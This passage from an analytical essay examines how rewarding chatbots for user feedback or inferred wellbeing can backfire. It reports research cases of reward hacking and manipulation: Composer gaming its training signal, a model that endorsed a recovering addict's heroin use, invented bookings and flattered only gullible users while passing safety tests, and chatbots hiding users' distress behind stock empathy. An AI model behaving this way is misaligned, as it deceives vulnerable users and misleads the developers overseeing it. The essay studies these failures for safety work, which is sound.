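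The rollback didn't remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it valued for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for cases spread over the spring and summer.

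A wellbeing score is, in principle, a big improvement on a thumbs-up. If the chatbot tells someone that they owe their sister an apology, they may give it a thumbs-down and still end up better off, and a good measure of wellbeing would reward the chatbot for that. But both signals come from the user. The newsletter Interconnects quotes John Schulman, a co-author of Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With a wellbeing score, a classifier does the judging, but its evidence still comes from the person the chatbot is talking to and can please.

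In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August 2025 it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5.

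Sycophancy is less of a problem now, but it is still common in some of the conversations that matter most for a wellbeing reward. Anthropic's 2026 figures, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, show sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, conversations about relationships, such as one about a breakup, are among those in which current models are most likely to agree too readily. A wellbeing reward would increase the pressure to agree if agreement makes people sound happier.

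### A parallel from coding

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and releases it again, as often as every five hours. An A/B test showed small gains that appear real. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor presumably has to infer dissatisfaction from what programmers type, so that measure loosely resembles a wellbeing score.

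Composer also learned two ways to cheat. The first involved tool calls, which coding models use to do things like open files. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A wellbeing reward could have a similar gap if the developer discarded conversations that were too short for the classifier to judge, because the chatbot could avoid a bad score by cutting a difficult conversation short.

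Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask fewer questions, so there is no single symptom to look for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people who are trying to get something done are less likely than a benchmark to reward a bad response. This is convincing for code, since a programmer notices when the model stops writing any and Cursor can check whether an edit is kept. It is less convincing for replies to a grieving person, who has no similar way to test them.

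### Simulated users and harmful advice

Deliberately training a chatbot to mislead vulnerable users would be unethical, which limits experiments with real people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

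Training ran in a loop. The chatbot had a large number of conversations, the simulated users scored them, and the researchers kept the best sixteenth and the worst sixteenth. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst, then started again with the new version. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations, which fell into four groups:

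- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drink or gamble, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and their later ratings depended partly on what they decided.
- In political conversations, users asked for the chatbot's opinion in a way that revealed their own.

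The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four groups of conversations within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose asked about taking heroin before a critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea. In booking conversations, it reported reservations that didn't exist. In political conversations, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, and in one case it praised Stalin's use of violence.

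The advice conversations come closest to a wellbeing reward. One user with a transplanted organ was tired of the side effects of the medicine that prevents rejection and asked whether it was safe to skip a dose. The chatbot encouraged a break, and the user skipped the dose and later reported feeling liberated. A classifier would give this message a very high score, which would accurately reflect how the user felt. But the danger to the organ wouldn't show in the conversation until much later, if ever.

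### Targeting 2% of users

Most people in a therapy conversation probably don't want a chatbot to endorse their worst impulses, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy experiment with a mix of users, of whom as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received notes about each user, presented as its memory of earlier chats, that described some users as easily influenced and others as independent. It learned to behave badly with the easily influenced users and well with nearly everyone else.

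In one comparison, a man wrote that he had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the trained chatbot praised him for facing the problem and offered to look into the causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Of 100 users, 98 rate an honest reply 8 out of 10 and a harmful one 2. The other two rate the honest reply 3 and the harmful one 9.

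| How the chatbot replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 7.90 |
| Harmfully to everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmfully to the two, honestly to the rest | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average reward by only 0.12 points, but it doesn't lower the reward from the other 98 users, so training favours it as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart. The developer sees a slightly better average, but with a million users, 20,000 would be getting harmful replies.

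The notes made it fairly easy for the chatbot to tell users apart. In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, it could also learn to do this from subtle differences in the first message, or from the user's second message alone, though it sometimes had a bit more trouble. The same differences between users would be present if the reward came from a wellbeing classifier. If some people sound happiest when the chatbot takes their side against their families, it can learn to pick them out without anyone labelling them as vulnerable.

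Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect these problems. Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, in which higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
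| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on the tests as before training, and the one trained to give dangerous advice scored better. Nothing in the tests marks the person as easily influenced, so they don't trigger the behaviour. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that it needed tests for sycophancy before launch. It did need them, but a model that flatters only the people most open to flattery could still pass tests of this general kind.

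Two attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped more. But in booking conversations, once lies were filtered out, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, when the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot emphasized how tiring subtitles can be.

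Reading a chatbot's reasoning might not expose the problem. When the researchers gave trained chatbots a private space to think before answering, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. Much more often, the reasoning was a distorted argument that the harmful reply was right.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In the advice conversations, for example, a user who made the harmful choice always had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some real people react in these ways, but it can't show how often they do.

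Simulated users also generally behave differently from real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which language models playing users were too predictable and cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A simulator that is too easily pleased may overstate how much reward bad behaviour would earn from real users, who sometimes get suspicious or check whether the restaurant has their reservation.

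Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to be like the simulated ones, since 2% was enough. This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish whether the true figure for therapy conversations is 5% or 0.01%, or whether a chatbot could recognise those people from what they type. Some failures also don't depend on a vulnerable minority, since anyone can be deceived about a booking when they can't see the error message.

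*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised real people while following a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. This supports the assumption that people can approve of advice that works against them, but it isn't evidence that training would produce such advice, because the researchers gave the model its objective directly.

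Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more people who are already in trouble, so the cases don't show that the training was responsible.

The simulations may understate the problem because most of the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to make the harmful behaviour significantly worse. A companion chatbot may talk to the same person hundreds of times over months, and a reward that covered that whole period could favour tactics that take more than two exchanges to work, such as gradually discouraging someone from calling their friends.

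## Users voice less distress without feeling less

A chatbot can raise its wellbeing score by getting users to say less about what is wrong. The classifier works from what users write, so a man who feels terrible but writes only about his spreadsheet gets the same score as one who feels fine. If he brings up his divorce, his score drops. Training will favour replies that make him less likely to bring it up, whether or not they help him.

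### How closing the topic pays

Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter and mentions that they haven't slept properly in weeks. The chatbot could discourage them from saying more in several ways:

- It could change the subject by going straight back to the letter.
- It could reassure them that everyone gets nervous about job hunting, so that they would have to contradict it to say more.
- It could wish them luck and end the chat.
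- It could give them a hotline number and leave it at that.
- It could polish the letter and never ask what is wrong.

All of these would look polite in a transcript, and the last is exactly what the user asked for.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can raise the reward. Of 100 users, 20 are distressed. One chatbot asks open questions, and 80% of the distressed users tell it how they feel. Another closes the topic, and only 30% do. In this example, the classifier never misreads a message, and anyone who doesn't mention distress looks well to it. The middle column adds the assumption that being asked and listened to relieves five people.

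| | Asks open questions | Asks, and relieves five people | Closes the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in distress | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Users who say so | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Users who look well | 84 | 88 | 94 |

The chatbot that helped five people scores 88 and the one that helped nobody scores 94, so training favors the second. The share of users who look unwell is the share in distress multiplied by the fraction of those users who say so. The second chatbot cuts that fraction by five-eighths by closing the topic, so the first would have to cut distress by more than five-eighths to score higher. It would need to relieve 13 of the 20 people in distress, which would be hard to do through conversation.

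Rewarding the change in score during a conversation, as in the breakup example, doesn't solve this. Say the user with the cover letter starts at 0.6. The chatbot asks why they are leaving their job, they describe a boss who humiliates them in meetings, and the score falls to 0.3. The chatbot loses 0.3 points for asking, when it would have lost nothing by just fixing the letter. When a user opens with their distress, the chatbot can raise the score either by helping them or by getting them onto another subject before the last message.

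Not asking matters because people often don't volunteer what is bothering them. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. It also describes interviews with women who had experienced domestic abuse, some of whom disclosed it only after somebody noticed something was wrong and asked. Clinicians therefore ask routinely. In the United States, the body that accredits healthcare organisations requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or older for suicidal thoughts.

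### Fewer questions from Meta's chatbot

The nearest direct evidence comes from the chatbot that Meta trained to earn heart reactions. Its follow-up questions fell by half, but Han and colleagues counted any question at the end of a reply, giving "How can I help you further?" as their example. Users lose little when a chatbot stops asking questions like that.

In one example, the chatbot asked how the user's day was going, and the user said they were unhappy. The baseline reply was sympathetic, asked whether they would like to talk about what was bothering them, and ended with "What's on your mind?" The reply that the reward model scored higher was nearly identical, but it replaced that last question with a reassurance that tough times are temporary and some resources. According to Han and colleagues, leaving out the follow-up question and offering resources makes a heart more likely.

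So a reward based on users' reactions can favour a reply that does a little less to draw the user out, though the preferred reply still asked whether the user wanted to talk about what was bothering them. The resources may also have been useful. The example is a single pair of replies, which the researchers picked because the scores were far apart. They don't report whether unhappy users went on to say less, or how those users felt.

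The cause may also differ from the one in the worked example. Training on hearts favours replies that sound like the end of a conversation, whereas a wellbeing score would penalise questions because of people's answers. Both rewards discourage questions, but Meta's experiment tested only training on hearts.

### Hiding a feeling and having it

People can show less distress and still feel just as much of it. In an experiment recounted in *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002), James Gross showed three groups of people a short film of an arm amputation. He asked one group to hide their reactions (suppression) and another to think about the film in a way that would stop them feeling anything (reappraisal). The third group just watched. Both instructions made people show less disgust, but only reappraisal made them feel less of it. The people who hid their reactions felt as disgusted as those who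 just watched, and their bodies showed more signs of stress.

In *Hiding feelings* (1997), 180 women watched sad, neutral and amusing films, and half of them hid their reactions. According to Gross's later review, hiding sadness didn't reduce it, but hiding amusement made people less amused. If that carried over to chatbots, one that discouraged emotional talk in general could leave users just as sad and less amused.

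The laboratory finding that hiding emotion adds bodily stress may not fully carry over to chatbots. Keeping a straight face through a film because an experimenter asks takes effort, but leaving a divorce out of a message to a chatbot may take none, so the extra stress might not appear. Bonanno et al. (2004) suggest that hiding emotion does harm mainly when people do it indiscriminately or chronically, which is a reason to worry more about a companion that someone talks to every night than about a chatbot they use twice a month. *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes* (Gross and John, 2003) found that people who habitually hide their feelings have more negative emotion, but this correlation could arise because people who feel bad more often have more to hide.

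### Why people hide distress

Users also have their own reasons to hide distress, apart from any discouragement by the chatbot. The best evidence on these reasons comes from therapy. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) collected short written answers from 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent had feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will, which some expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if something reduced the threat of hospitalization.

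This kind of hiding is common in some places. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 people in 12 countries who had at some point thought about suicide. The share who said they had ever denied or concealed those thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

People often hide only part of their distress. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, had told a therapist about the thoughts but not about being close to acting on them, explaining, "You don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you." This can look like recovery. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that a tenth of the posts described a false improvement that passed for progress.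 A chatbot would get a very good score from a user who cooperates, completes every exercise and says they feel calmer.

People may be more open with software, at least at first. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. In an experiment cited by Peart and colleagues, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely than people who thought a human was operating it. A wellbeing reward could make people less open with software.

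Rewarding a model for inferred wellbeing could lead users to voice less distress without feeling less, depending on whether they learn to hide distress from chatbots as people do from clinicians. No study appears to have measured how often users play down their distress to avoid a chatbot's safety responses, but there is evidence that some have a motive to do so. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About one in five (21.3%) had turned to it partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One explained that if they went into hospital, nobody would be available to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

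The participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Three replies offered crisis resources or a handover to a human, and three kept engaging with the person. Participants who hadn't had suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the first kind an average of 1.30 places higher than the second. The gap was 0.54 places among those who had, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. So the people most likely to set off a safety response showed the weakest preference for one. But they were ranking replies to a hypothetical message, and a weak preference doesn't prove that anyone would censor themselves.

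Safety responses can also annoy people. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who experienced scripted refusals and hotline messages as rejection. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT quoted in Willison (2025). Subscribers couldn't turn the switching off, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many were angry. A user who wanted to keep their favourite model could try to sound less upset. Some users probably did, though the complaints don't show it.

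A few findings suggest that people also hold back for other reasons. Some Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) kept their descriptions vague to protect their privacy. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. One had asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder instead of asking about herself.

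On social media, people write "unalive" so that moderation software won't remove a post about suicide. Chatbot users could develop similar codes if plain words kept getting them a hotline number. A developer could train the classifier on each new code, but only after users had adopted it, and until then the inferred wellbeing score would rise.

### Fewer warning signs

The words that lower a wellbeing score are often the ones a safety system relies on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. A user who doesn't express that intent won't trigger the referral.

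In the earlier example of 10,000 users, 200 were in crisis and a classifier caught 90% of them, assuming that all 200 wrote something it could detect. If 80% of them write something detectable, it catches 144 people. If the chatbot has learned to end discussion of distress and only 30% do, it catches 54. The company's count of detected crises would fall by more than 60% with the same 200 users in crisis, and anyone who didn't know why would mistake the drop for a large improvement.

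Chatbots are already much worse at noticing hints than plain statements. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks in which the user gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version all five signs come in a single message, and in the other they are spread across the conversation. The support workers set the standard for a good response, which ranged from gently suggesting support to stopping the task. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came in one message, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 met it in 68–97% of conversations and Claude Opus 5 in 59–87%.

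The user gave the same information in both versions. A reward that makes people less explicit would turn conversations like the first into ones like the second, or remove some of the signs altogether. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested mental health chatbots on simulated users and likewise found that the chatbots recognised direct statements about suicide but missed indirect ones, such as a user wondering whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. It recommends that chatbots assess the risk before they reassure the user. A wellbeing reward would favour reassuring first, because reassurance may end the discussion of suicide, while assessing the risk requires asking about it.

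Some people show their distress only to a chatbot. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of these had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman who died after confiding in the chatbot. Her mother learned of the nearly 1,800-page conversation only months later, when the daughter's best friend looked through her laptop.

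Giving out a hotline number is not an adequate substitute for asking. None of the 53 people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after talking to the AI, even when it kept referring them to one. One person found the referrals so frustrating that they gave up and went to sleep. Varadarajan and colleagues detected no link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and users contacting a professional. But users whose chatbot had suggested a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These findings rely on people's recollections, and the chatbot may have suggested friends mostly to people who had friends. Still, a hotline number is the easiest of these replies for a developer to defend, and it may do little more than end the discussion.

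A sensible developer would exclude conversations that a classifier flags as crises from the wellbeing reward. This protects the people in those conversations, but not the person with the cover letter, whom the classifier won't flag unless the chatbot first asks about the weeks without sleep.

### When saying less is better

Users may also voice less distress because they feel better. The people who reappraised Gross's film showed less disgust because they felt less. If a chatbot helps someone see that a breakup wasn't entirely their fault, they will probably write about it less, and the higher score will be accurate. Changing the subject can help too. Gross lists turning one's attention elsewhere among the ordinary ways people manage emotions, and his examples include both counting ceiling tiles to get through an upsetting conversation and going over a problem again and again.

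Going over a worry repeatedly can do harm. An advocate for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) told Ajmani and colleagues that asking for reassurance is a very common compulsion. A frightening thought makes the person anxious, they look for reassurance, and getting it reinforces the cycle. She thought a chatbot would sometimes help more by saying that it's fine not to know. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work with a similar argument about anxiety and OCD. Peart and colleagues cite interviews in which some users said that a chatbot's follow-up questions kept returning them to the same worries and made the conversation hard to end.

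This evidence is thin, but the point is plausible. If a user is still discussing an ex at 1:40 a.m., a fifth open question about what went wrong could easily be worse for them than a suggestion to go to bed. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 16% of people went to sleep after talking to the AI. The researchers count this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, but consider it a less desirable outcome than seeking help.

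A developer can't fix the reward by reversing it. A chatbot rewarded whenever users disclosed distress would learn to keep them talking about it, and would get the most reward from users who never felt better.

### Telling relief from silence

To tell whether users feel less distress or only voice less, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on what they tell the chatbot. The simplest is a short private questionnaire for a random sample of users in an A/B test, with the answers kept from both the chatbot and the classifier. In the worked example, the developer would find 15 distressed people per 100 with the chatbot that asks and relieves five, and 20 per 100 with the one that closes the topic, which reverses the ranking by score. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 900 answers for each version, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.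 That is a small number for a company with millions of users, though the sample would also have to include people who have stopped using the chatbot.

With users' permission, the developer could then match the questionnaire answers to the conversations and work out what share of distressed people say so in the chat. In the example, this would be 80% for one chatbot and 30% for the other. If the share stays level during training while questionnaire scores improve, the chatbot is probably helping. If the share drops and the scores don't improve, people are only saying less about their distress.

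Questionnaires also miss some distress. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* is based on interviews with patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a standard form and then attempted suicide within 60 days. If people in both groups hide the same amount of distress, the comparison still shows which group is more distressed. Anonymity would encourage honesty, but it would also prevent the company from following up with someone who reports being in danger.

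An easier check is for the app itself to show the same open question, in fixed words that training can't change, at the end of a random sample of conversations with each version. If users of the second chatbot had much more left to say, it had probably been discouraging them from saying it. The developer should run this check early, because someone whose concerns a chatbot has dismissed for months may give the fixed question only a polite answer too.

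## Models learn to sound like therapists

A chatbot can also raise its wellbeing score by using caring phrases, even if the classifier is given only the user's messages. The reward model that predicts the classifier's scores still takes the chatbot's replies as input, so it can learn that caring phrases tend to come before good outcomes.

Suppose half of all past replies to unhappy users were good and half were poor. The inferred wellbeing score rose after 70% of the good replies and 40% of the poor ones. The phrase "that sounds really hard" appeared in 80% of the good replies and 20% of the poor ones, because people who write attentive replies tend to include both sympathy and something useful. The score then rose after 64% of replies with the phrase and 46% of replies without it, even though the phrase itself made no difference.

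A reward model that can't distinguish good advice from bad will attribute those 18 points to the phrase. The chatbot can add the phrase to every reply more easily than it can give better advice. Once every reply contains the phrase, it no longer predicts anything, but the reward model will keep scoring replies higher for including it until someone retrains the model.

### What a transcript leaves out

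A therapist seeing someone who can't sleep after a breakup would want to know whether the sleeplessness is new and whether the person is safe. They might let the person be sad for a while before suggesting anything. Eventually they would probably question the idea that the breakup was entirely the person's fault, and a week later they would ask how things had gone.

Much of therapy doesn't look good in a transcript of one night's conversation. Assessment looks like a string of questions, challenging the user may make them sound worse, and the follow-up hasn't happened yet. The parts that look good are validation, repeating people's feelings back to them, and coping tips, which are the easiest to imitate.

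Extra warmth can also make a reply worse. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) argues, for example, that a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who is having flashbacks needs a neutral, grounding reply, and that "That must be terrifying – you're so brave" could make things worse. An empathy classifier would probably score the second reply higher.

Professionals' judgements of a chatbot can differ sharply from judgements of its tone. In Peart and colleagues' experiment, the support workers who set the standard looked at what the chatbot did about the warning signs, so a sympathetic tone wasn't enough.

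### RLVER's simulated users

In *RLVER*, researchers at Tencent trained a chatbot to make simulated users feel better. Each conversation worked like this:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting sincere praise.
2. The chatbot replied to the person's opening message.
3. The simulator worked out what the reply meant, whether it suited the hidden wish and how the person would feel about it. It then moved an emotion score, which ran from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
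4. The simulator wrote the person's next message in a mood that matched the score. At 100 the person said thank you and left, and below 10 they left unhappy.
5. The final score, divided by 100, became the reward for the conversation.

The chatbot started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with about 7 billion parameters. The best version had to write out its reasoning before each reply.

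| | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient benchmark (out of 100) | 13.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% | 51% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% | 4% |
| Everyday chat (out of 100) | 37.8 | 62.1 | 80.9 |

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 is large, but the Sentient benchmark closely resembles the training. It uses the same simulator, normally with the same model playing the users, and the same eight hidden wishes. Only the 100 scenarios are new.

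The everyday chat test uses the same kind of simulator but differs a little more from the training conversations, because its users just want to talk. The trained model improved there too, but it scored almost 19 points below GPT-4o, which it had nearly matched on the main benchmark. Part of the gain was therefore probably specific to the kind of conversation it had trained on. Its score also fell to 59.6 when the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please.

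About a quarter of the training users wanted praise for what they had done or agreement that they weren't at fault. The chatbot could earn a high reward from these users by praising or agreeing with them, whether or not they deserved it. Another 38% wanted usable advice, a critical analysis of the problem or help reflecting on their own part in it, so the reward didn't favor only flattery.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the strategies in the chatbot's replies, and the measured frequency of what *RLVER* calls "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in the best version. Praise also became more common, while advice specific to the user's situation stayed rare. Models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on generic lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone".

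"Deep empathy" is a generous label for a category that includes restating the user's problem and telling a story about oneself. In one example from the labelling instructions, a supporter recalls a hard final year of school and says they "cried secretly under the quilt several times". This might comfort someone if it came from a friend, but a chatbot would be making it up.

### The case that the model learned real skill

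*RLVER* argues that the model became more empathetic rather than just finding a trick to raise its score. A language model that judged the conversations rated it higher on five abilities, including insight into the user's problem and useful suggestions. Longer replies alone didn't explain its better scores, and its results in mathematics and coding hardly changed.

The best evidence is the change in how advice affected the simulated user's emotion score. Before training, replies containing advice lowered the score by about 4 points on average. After training, they raised it, though the model gave advice only occasionally. The researchers conclude that the model had learned when and how to give advice, which is a large part of good counselling.

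This argument is reasonable, and some of the skill is probably real. A model that has to infer what someone wants may well get better at it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships. But a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards, as with the traffic simulator in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. The finding that the model timed its advice better also relies on the same emotion score that the model was trained to raise.

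*RLVER* calls the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from recorded reasoning. A developer can use that record to check how the simulator reached a score, but can't check the score against a real person's feelings because the user is simulated.

A further experiment makes it harder to rule out a trick. The ordinary simulated users sometimes responded well to general encouragement that missed what they wanted, while the harder users responded well only if the chatbot addressed their actual wish. Training on the harder users instead of the ordinary ones lowered the score on the main benchmark from 61.7 to 19.8 for the version without the thinking step, and from 79.2 to 66.4 for the version with it.

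One explanation is that much of the original gain came from general encouragement. The researchers prefer the explanation that strict users give a weak model too little reward to learn from at the start. The results fit both. Ratings from real people who had talked to each version would help decide between the two explanations.

### Stock phrases under optimisation

Reward hacking in emotional conversations often looks like a bad imitation of a counselling technique. Zhang and Ive trained GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, on dialogue from *In Treatment*, a television series about therapy. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that combined five automatic scores, including one from an empathy classifier and one for how closely the reply matched the meaning of the user's message.

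When a user didn't know how to respond to texts from an ex, the model sometimes replied, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Therapists also repeat what people say, usually to check that they have understood or to get the person to say more. Zhang and Ive suspect that the model did it because they had given too much weight to similarity between the reply and the user's message, and a paraphrase is very similar to the original.

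The model also had to label each reply with the emotion a therapist should show. Its labels were right 99.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for GPT-2 before any of this training. Most of the therapist's lines in the data were neutral, and the model had learned to favour that label, so its accuracy doesn't show near-perfect emotional judgement. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. After reinforcement learning, the model's score for emotional validation rose from 1.53 to 1.64, and its score for practical helpfulness rose from 1.48 to 1.49. These are small changes on a sample of 100, and all of the scores are poor.

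More recently, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found similar habits in a model rewarded for replies that another language model judged to be good. The trained model restated details from the conversation, asked unnecessary clarifying questions and piled up affirmations and polite phrases. Filtering out the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length led to new ones. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers hadn't used in training, so a better scorer should reduce the problem.

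*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example from counselling. Someone says their wife made them smile that day, because they met after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. A model trained on a reward model alone answers "I love how you framed it", then asks what she was like "on that first date", though nobody had mentioned a first date. The example was presumably chosen to make the paper's method look good, but it is a clear case of a model getting the tone right while getting the facts wrong.

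Stock advice could also become a form of reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) count overly cautious replies as reward hacking, along with replies that copy the surface of a good style without the substance. A chatbot that told every unhappy user to exercise and get enough sleep would arguably be doing both. Exercise and sleep are good for most people, so a reward model is unlikely to penalize the advice. But the advice is so general that the chatbot could give it to almost anyone, including people who have already tried it.

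*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in an emotion-recognition model rather than a chatbot. The model was given videos of people and listed the emotions they showed, and its reward depended on how well the list matched human labels. Synonyms weren't penalized and every extra word was another chance of a match, so the model produced long strings of emotion words. A penalty for long lists fixed this with almost no loss in performance.

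A chatbot could do the same thing less obviously. If it tells someone who has just been through a breakup, "It sounds like you're hurt, and maybe angry, and also a bit relieved", it will nearly always be partly right. Users may feel understood for the same reason people recognise themselves in horoscopes.

Testing a reward model before training may not reveal which habits it will encourage. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared two reward models for empathetic dialogue. The one that predicted people's preferences slightly better led to severe reward hacking during training. Training stayed stable with the other, which compared each reply with a reference answer and marked it pass or fail.

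### What warmth does to accuracy

Meta's models became more cheerful when it trained them on hearts, and a wellbeing reward would plausibly push a chatbot towards warmth as well. This would matter more if a warm tone also changed what the chatbot says, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

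The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew when users said how they felt or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
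| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

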